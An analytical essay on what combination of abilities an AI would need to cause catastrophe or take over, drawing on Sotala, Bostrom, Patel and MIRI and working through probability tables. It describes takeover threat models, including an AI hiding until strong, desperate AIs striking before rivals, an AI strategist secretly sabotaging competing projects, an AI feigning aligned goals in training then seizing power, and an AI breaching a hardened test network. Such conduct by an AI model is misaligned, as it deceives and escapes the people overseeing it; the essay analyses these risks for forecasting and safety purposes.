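Arguments about superintelligence usually have two steps: an AI could become superintelligent, and a superintelligence could take over the world. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), points out that the second step works only because a superintelligence is assumed to have whatever abilities a takeover requires. An AI with only those abilities, which Sotala calls "crucial capabilities", would be just as dangerous. He doesn't have a complete list, so he concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, which could all do major damage.

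How capable an AI must be to cause harm depends on the type of harm and on the world's defences. An AI skilled enough at designing viruses to cause a disaster today might do little damage in a world that could make and distribute a vaccine within days. Some harms require no superhuman ability. For example, whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

Sotala also distinguishes two levels of success. A "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. A "major strategic advantage", Sotala's term, is a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. An AI whose attack killed half of humanity and wrecked the AI's own computers would have had a major advantage but not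 a decisive one.

An AI would probably need fewer abilities to gain a major advantage than to rule the world. It could start an epidemic with skill in biology and one careless helper, but to take over it would also have to defeat the survivors and keep its own machines running.

An AI with only a few abilities might also act sooner than we expect. In Bostrom's story, the system hides until it is strong enough to win, but Sotala argues that a rival AI can make waiting a mistake. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over today and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year, but there is a 90 per cent chance that its rival will have won by then. Waiting gives it only a 6 per cent chance, so it does better to act now. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

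People may also make up for abilities the AI lacks. An AI that can neither hack nor persuade could still get free if its owners released it to make money or because they trusted it. In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the advice of an AI strategist that never officially leaves its confinement. The advice makes the company too powerful for anyone to stop, and code the AI wrote secretly sabotages competing projects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts deliberate release by humans as a possible way to lose control of AI.

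Sotala's argument answers the objection that intelligence has many dimensions, because an AI has to excel only in those that matter for the harm. But the argument doesn't identify those dimensions. The publisher's summary of Sotala's chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, places crucial capabilities anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence. That range is too wide to forecast a date.

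### A few strengths and plenty of time

Bostrom also thinks a few strengths could be enough, but under very different conditions. He imagines a "wise singleton", a single agent or well-coordinated group that has no opponents, is patient, and takes care to avoid disasters that could destroy it. A set of abilities exceeds the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if a wise singleton with those abilities could eventually colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe.

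Bostrom thinks this threshold is very low. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises his view, skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas would exceed it. Humanity's present abilities would too, and he suggests that people with stone axes may already have passed it 20,000 years ago. An unopposed agent can use the abilities it has to acquire the ones it lacks, and most of its mistakes only delay it.

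The threshold is of little use for judging whether an AI could take power, because its definition assumes that nobody is there to prevent it. Humanity has the necessary abilities but is neither united nor especially patient. Separability therefore matters a great deal to whether a system could gain sole control by 2035, and much less to what a system already in sole control could do over a million years.

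Even over shorter periods, Bostrom is unsure whether a system could have some superpowers and be unable to acquire the rest. He can imagine an engineering AI that designs molecular machines from a user's rough description and has no other skills. But he thinks such an AI might need much broader abilities to understand the request, predict how the design would behave in the real world, deal with malfunctions and obtain materials.

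### Near the top in everything

Some sceptics believe that an AI would have to be close to the best at almost everything on Bostrom's list, because it would face opponents who excelled at each part. They expect the best AIs to be specialists, by analogy with people. General intelligence helps people with nearly every job, yet the best hackers, negotiators, scientists and generals are all different people.

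Talent alone doesn't explain why nobody leads six professions. If six talents were independent, only one person in 10¹⁸ would be in the top 0.1 per cent for all six, so we would expect nobody to qualify. But correlations between mental abilities average about 0.3 to 0.5. If the talents followed a bell curve even at the extremes, about 30 people alive today would qualify at a correlation of 0.3, and about 4,000 at 0.5. A better explanation is that each profession takes years to master, and a career is too short for six.

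An AI faces much less of this pressure, because a company can train one model on every subject at once. The sceptics' case is stronger when the opponents are other AIs. A company that spent its whole training budget on hacking might well do better at it than a company that split the same budget among six domains. In that case, no single AI would lead in everything. But one organisation could run six specialists together, so specialisation is a stronger reason to doubt that one system will dominate than that one organisation will.

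### Working out the odds

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* names the two extremes. In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, for example, has six conditions, all of which must be met. Any one of several conditions is enough in a disjunctive model, as in the argument of Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. Real disasters can combine the two by requiring either A and B together or C alone.

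Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of being superhuman in each of Bostrom's six domains by some date. The table gives the chance that it will have the abilities each outcome requires, under three assumptions. The "mixed" column assumes a 50 per cent chance that a common cause, such as the success or failure of a new training method, makes the AI superhuman in all six domains or in none. Otherwise, the six are independent.

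| The outcome requires | Independent | Mixed | All move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six domains | 0.07% | 15% | 30% |
| Three particular domains | 2.7% | 16% | 30% |
| Any three domains | 26% | 28% | 30% |
| Any one domain | 88% | 59% | 30% |

If the domains are independent, the chance that the AI has all six is 0.3⁶, or 0.07 per cent, and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. If the AI must have either all six or none, both chances are 30 per cent. Each mixed figure is halfway between the figures in the other two columns.

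The AI is superhuman in 1.8 domains on average in all three columns. Correlation affects only how likely its successes are to occur together. It greatly raises the forecast for an outcome that needs every domain, lowers the forecast for one that needs any one domain, and hardly changes the forecast for one that needs any three.

Correlation also determines how much a breakthrough in one domain should change our forecast for the others. Suppose the AI turns out to be superhuman at hacking. If the domains are independent, its chance of being superhuman at persuasion is still 30 per cent. In the mixed case that chance rises to 65 per cent, and the chance that the AI is superhuman in all six domains rises from 15 to 50 per cent.

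A forecaster who treats steps as independent can make almost any takeover look impossible by dividing it into enough of them. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* warns against this and against the opposite mistake of failing to multiply the probabilities an argument needs. The remedy is to estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. In the mixed case, the six probabilities are then 30, 65, 84, 94, 98 and 99 per cent, which multiply to the correct 15 per cent. Multiplying six probabilities of 30 per cent would give an answer about 200 times too low.

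People who list many routes to disaster can overestimate the total risk by treating the routes as independent. Six routes with a 30 per cent chance each give a combined chance of 88 per cent only if they are independent. If all six depend entirely on the same breakthrough, the combined chance is still 30 per cent.

On the same figures, how much removing an ability helps depends on how many domains the outcome needs. Permanently removing one domain prevents an outcome that needs all six, but if any one domain is enough and the domains are independent, it lowers the chance only from 88 to 83 per cent.

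Both results assume that the AI can't use one ability to acquire another. Bostrom thinks that a system could obtain all six superpowers by starting with intelligence amplification alone, or with strategizing and social manipulation together. If both routes always worked, the chance of eventually having all six would be 36 per cent even with independent domains, instead of 0.07 per cent. No degree of correlation in the table raises the chance that much. But the AI would need time to acquire the other abilities, and if the routes worked only half the time, the increase would be much smaller.

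### When nobody knows what is required

Researchers who study loss of control, where AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it, haven't settled which row of the table applies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that experts disagree about the combination and level of abilities an AI would need for this to happen. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no consensus on which abilities are necessary, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous.

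The proposed accounts differ in kind. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), one paper emphasises deception, programming and long-term planning. Another describes an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims during training and seizes power after they deploy it. That AI would need to deceive people for a long time, which Yudkowsky's mail-order DNA plan might not require.

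Uncertainty about which abilities an outcome requires affects a forecast much less if those abilities rise together. Suppose an AI system has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the required level in each of six domains. If the domains are independent, the chance of the outcome is 0.07 per cent if it requires all six and 88 per cent if any one is enough. A forecaster who gave those two cases equal weight would say 44 per cent, which is far from the right answer in either case. If the domains always move together, the chance is 30 per cent whatever the outcome requires. AI systems' benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, but the benchmarks barely cover persuasion or strategy, so we can't assume that those abilities follow the rest.

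Tests of single abilities have a similar limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes existing demonstrations as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that a system could escape human control. One strong result might be enough to cause alarm under a disjunctive model, but it would leave most of the forecast unresolved under a conjunctive one.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends measures that don't depend on knowing which abilities are dangerous. Developers would give an AI only the permissions and "affordances" (resources and opportunities for affecting the world) that its task requires. An AI with no access to a laboratory can't run experiments in it, however good it is at biology. This works less well for an AI whose job requires broad access, such as one that runs a company's computer network.

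### When one ability lags behind

These calculations treat an ability as either superhuman or not, but a real system's abilities improve by different amounts. Suppose an AI scores 1 on each of six abilities, then becomes ten times better at five of them and no better at the sixth. Its overall improvement on a task depends on how the task combines the six abilities.

| What determines performance | Overall improvement | A similar task |
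|---|---|---|
| The strongest ability | 10 times | A harm that one ability can cause alone |
| Arithmetic mean | 8.5 times | Selling six unrelated services |
| Harmonic mean | 4 times | Completing six stages in sequence |
| The weakest ability | None | Running an assembly line |

If five abilities improve tenfold and a sixth doesn't improve, the arithmetic mean of the six multipliers is (5 × 10 + 1) / 6, or 8.5. This mean suits a business that sells software, translation, designs and other services separately. If the AI's negotiating doesn't improve, the business earns no more from negotiation but ten times as much from the rest. Economic productivity often works like this, as long as customers want more of what the AI does well.

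The harmonic mean is 6 / (5 × 1/10 + 1), or 4. It suits a project whose stages follow one another, such as developing a drug. If each of six stages used to take a month and five become ten times faster, those five now take half a month in total and the sixth still takes a month, so the project takes a month and a half instead of six months. Even if the five stages became instantaneous, the project would still take a month, so it could never become more than six times faster. Much of technology research is like this, and so is AI research when one step is hard to automate.

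A covert attack on a well-guarded network can fail because of one weak ability, just as one slow station limits the output of an assembly line. Defenders who notice the intruder can shut it out, however good it is at exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra's weak point is evasion, so further gains in exploitation would do little to help it against such defenders.

A weak ability limits a task only if it falls short of what the task requires. Yudkowsky's mail-order plan needs superhuman skill at designing molecules but only enough persuasion to fool one gullible person. An AI whose persuasion never improved beyond that level would be no less able to carry out the plan. If an ability did fall short, the AI might hire someone who has it or choose a plan that doesn't need it. Forecasters who assume that a system's weakest ability always limits what it can do are likely to underestimate a system that can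 choose its own methods, particularly if it has money and time.

### From ability to power

A system could have every ability a plan requires and still fail to gain power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises this problem in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin must be the most intelligent people alive. If intelligence is instead skill with abstract ideas, it seems to have little to do with extreme power, since physicists don't run the world.

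Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. AI companies are training their systems on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that this brings much power.

Patel's examples support the view that scientific ability and political power vary fairly independently among people. They don't show that a system with all of Bostrom's superpowers would be weak, because a physicist who lacks influence has at most one of the six. Someone with superhuman skill at social manipulation might acquire the trust Patel has in mind.

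But authority isn't an ability, and his point about it is harder to answer. A president who leaves office keeps every skill but loses command of the army. An AI that could give orders as well as any president would still need people to obey them. It could try to persuade or pay people to obey, but either would take time and might attract attention.

One reader replied that intelligence can be important for gaining power without being the only thing that matters, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. On this view, charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks matter too. Gaining power would then be like other tasks where one weak ability can limit the result. Both a brilliant physicist with no charisma and a charismatic person who can't follow a briefing would fail to gain it.

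The same reader raised a more serious difficulty for Patel, which is that one person alone on the savannah isn't very powerful but a large enough group is, and an AI can form a group by copying itself and sharing its memories. A reply to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that people have to combine their skills, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct other people. An AI could in principle have a physicist's understanding and a politician's instincts in one mind, and thousands of nearly identical copies could then pursue the same goal.

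Patel's own evidence partly supports this reply. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly related to individuals' income but strongly related to nations' success. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain gained an empire partly because it had many people like him. If intelligence benefits groups so much more than individuals, Trevithick is a poor analogy for a system that can become a group overnight.

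Copying a system multiplies its strengths but does not fix its weaknesses. If the system is bad at evasion, a thousand copies of it will be bad at evasion too. The copies also have to coordinate, which *AI 2027* treats as a skill they must learn. And they may trust one another completely while nobody else trusts them.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI outthinking the world. This should change what we forecast, because a firm could combine a superb coding system with a separate negotiating system and human managers, and so have all these abilities even if no single AI did. In Sotala's "gradual takeover", which also needs no brilliant plan, companies and governments hand over one function after another because the AIs do the work well, until people depend on them.

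### Elephants and mice

*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book, raises several objections to the way Bostrom argues from intelligence to power. Davis asks whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. He also objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity and assumes that an AI would quickly gain technological, social and psychological abilities great enough to defeat eight billion people. Davis adds that a faster machine only saves time, because a machine that runs ten times slower can do the same work in ten times as long.

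The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It denies that Bostrom's argument requires omnipotence, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has limits. It also argues that saving time is exactly the advantage to worry about, and that elephants have no comparable advantage over mice. At a million times human speed, a group of AI scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

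MIRI acknowledges that thinking is only part of research. If a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, building the machine may take much longer than the thinking. Davis is right that speed alone doesn't guarantee a matching increase in power, but he is less convincing about tasks that a system can finish by thinking or by using a computer.

MIRI's reply addresses whether intelligence is a single quantity by changing the argument so that it doesn't need the word "intelligence". The philosopher David Chalmers had described systems whose programming ability lets them build still better programmers. If other reasoning abilities improve along with programming, they will rise rapidly too. MIRI therefore asks whether the abilities we care about would keep up with programming or lag far behind. It doesn't claim to have settled this question about separability.

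Davis's comparison of elephants with mice shows that greater mental capacity doesn't have to bring dominance, but it doesn't show that the next AI will be like an elephant. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* accepted that some supercomputers may already be like elephants, but found little comfort in this, because people also exist and mice have much more to fear from them.

Human history gives Davis some further support. Another participant pointed out that changes in intelligence can't account for the enormous growth in human power over the past 20,000 years, which came from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. Someone replied that stone-age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both observations fit the idea that intelligence gives a moderate advantage at first and a much larger one once a species has built up a culture.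 Unlike elephants, an AI can start with most of humanity's written knowledge.

Davis advised giving every machine an off switch it can't block, and running power grids and nuclear weapons on conventional programs whose behaviour people understand well. He thought protecting those programs from AI would be much like protecting them from human saboteurs. This advice could keep a very able system from gaining power, but only if the system isn't too good at hacking. By late 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption, because GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardened test network, although that network had no active defenders.
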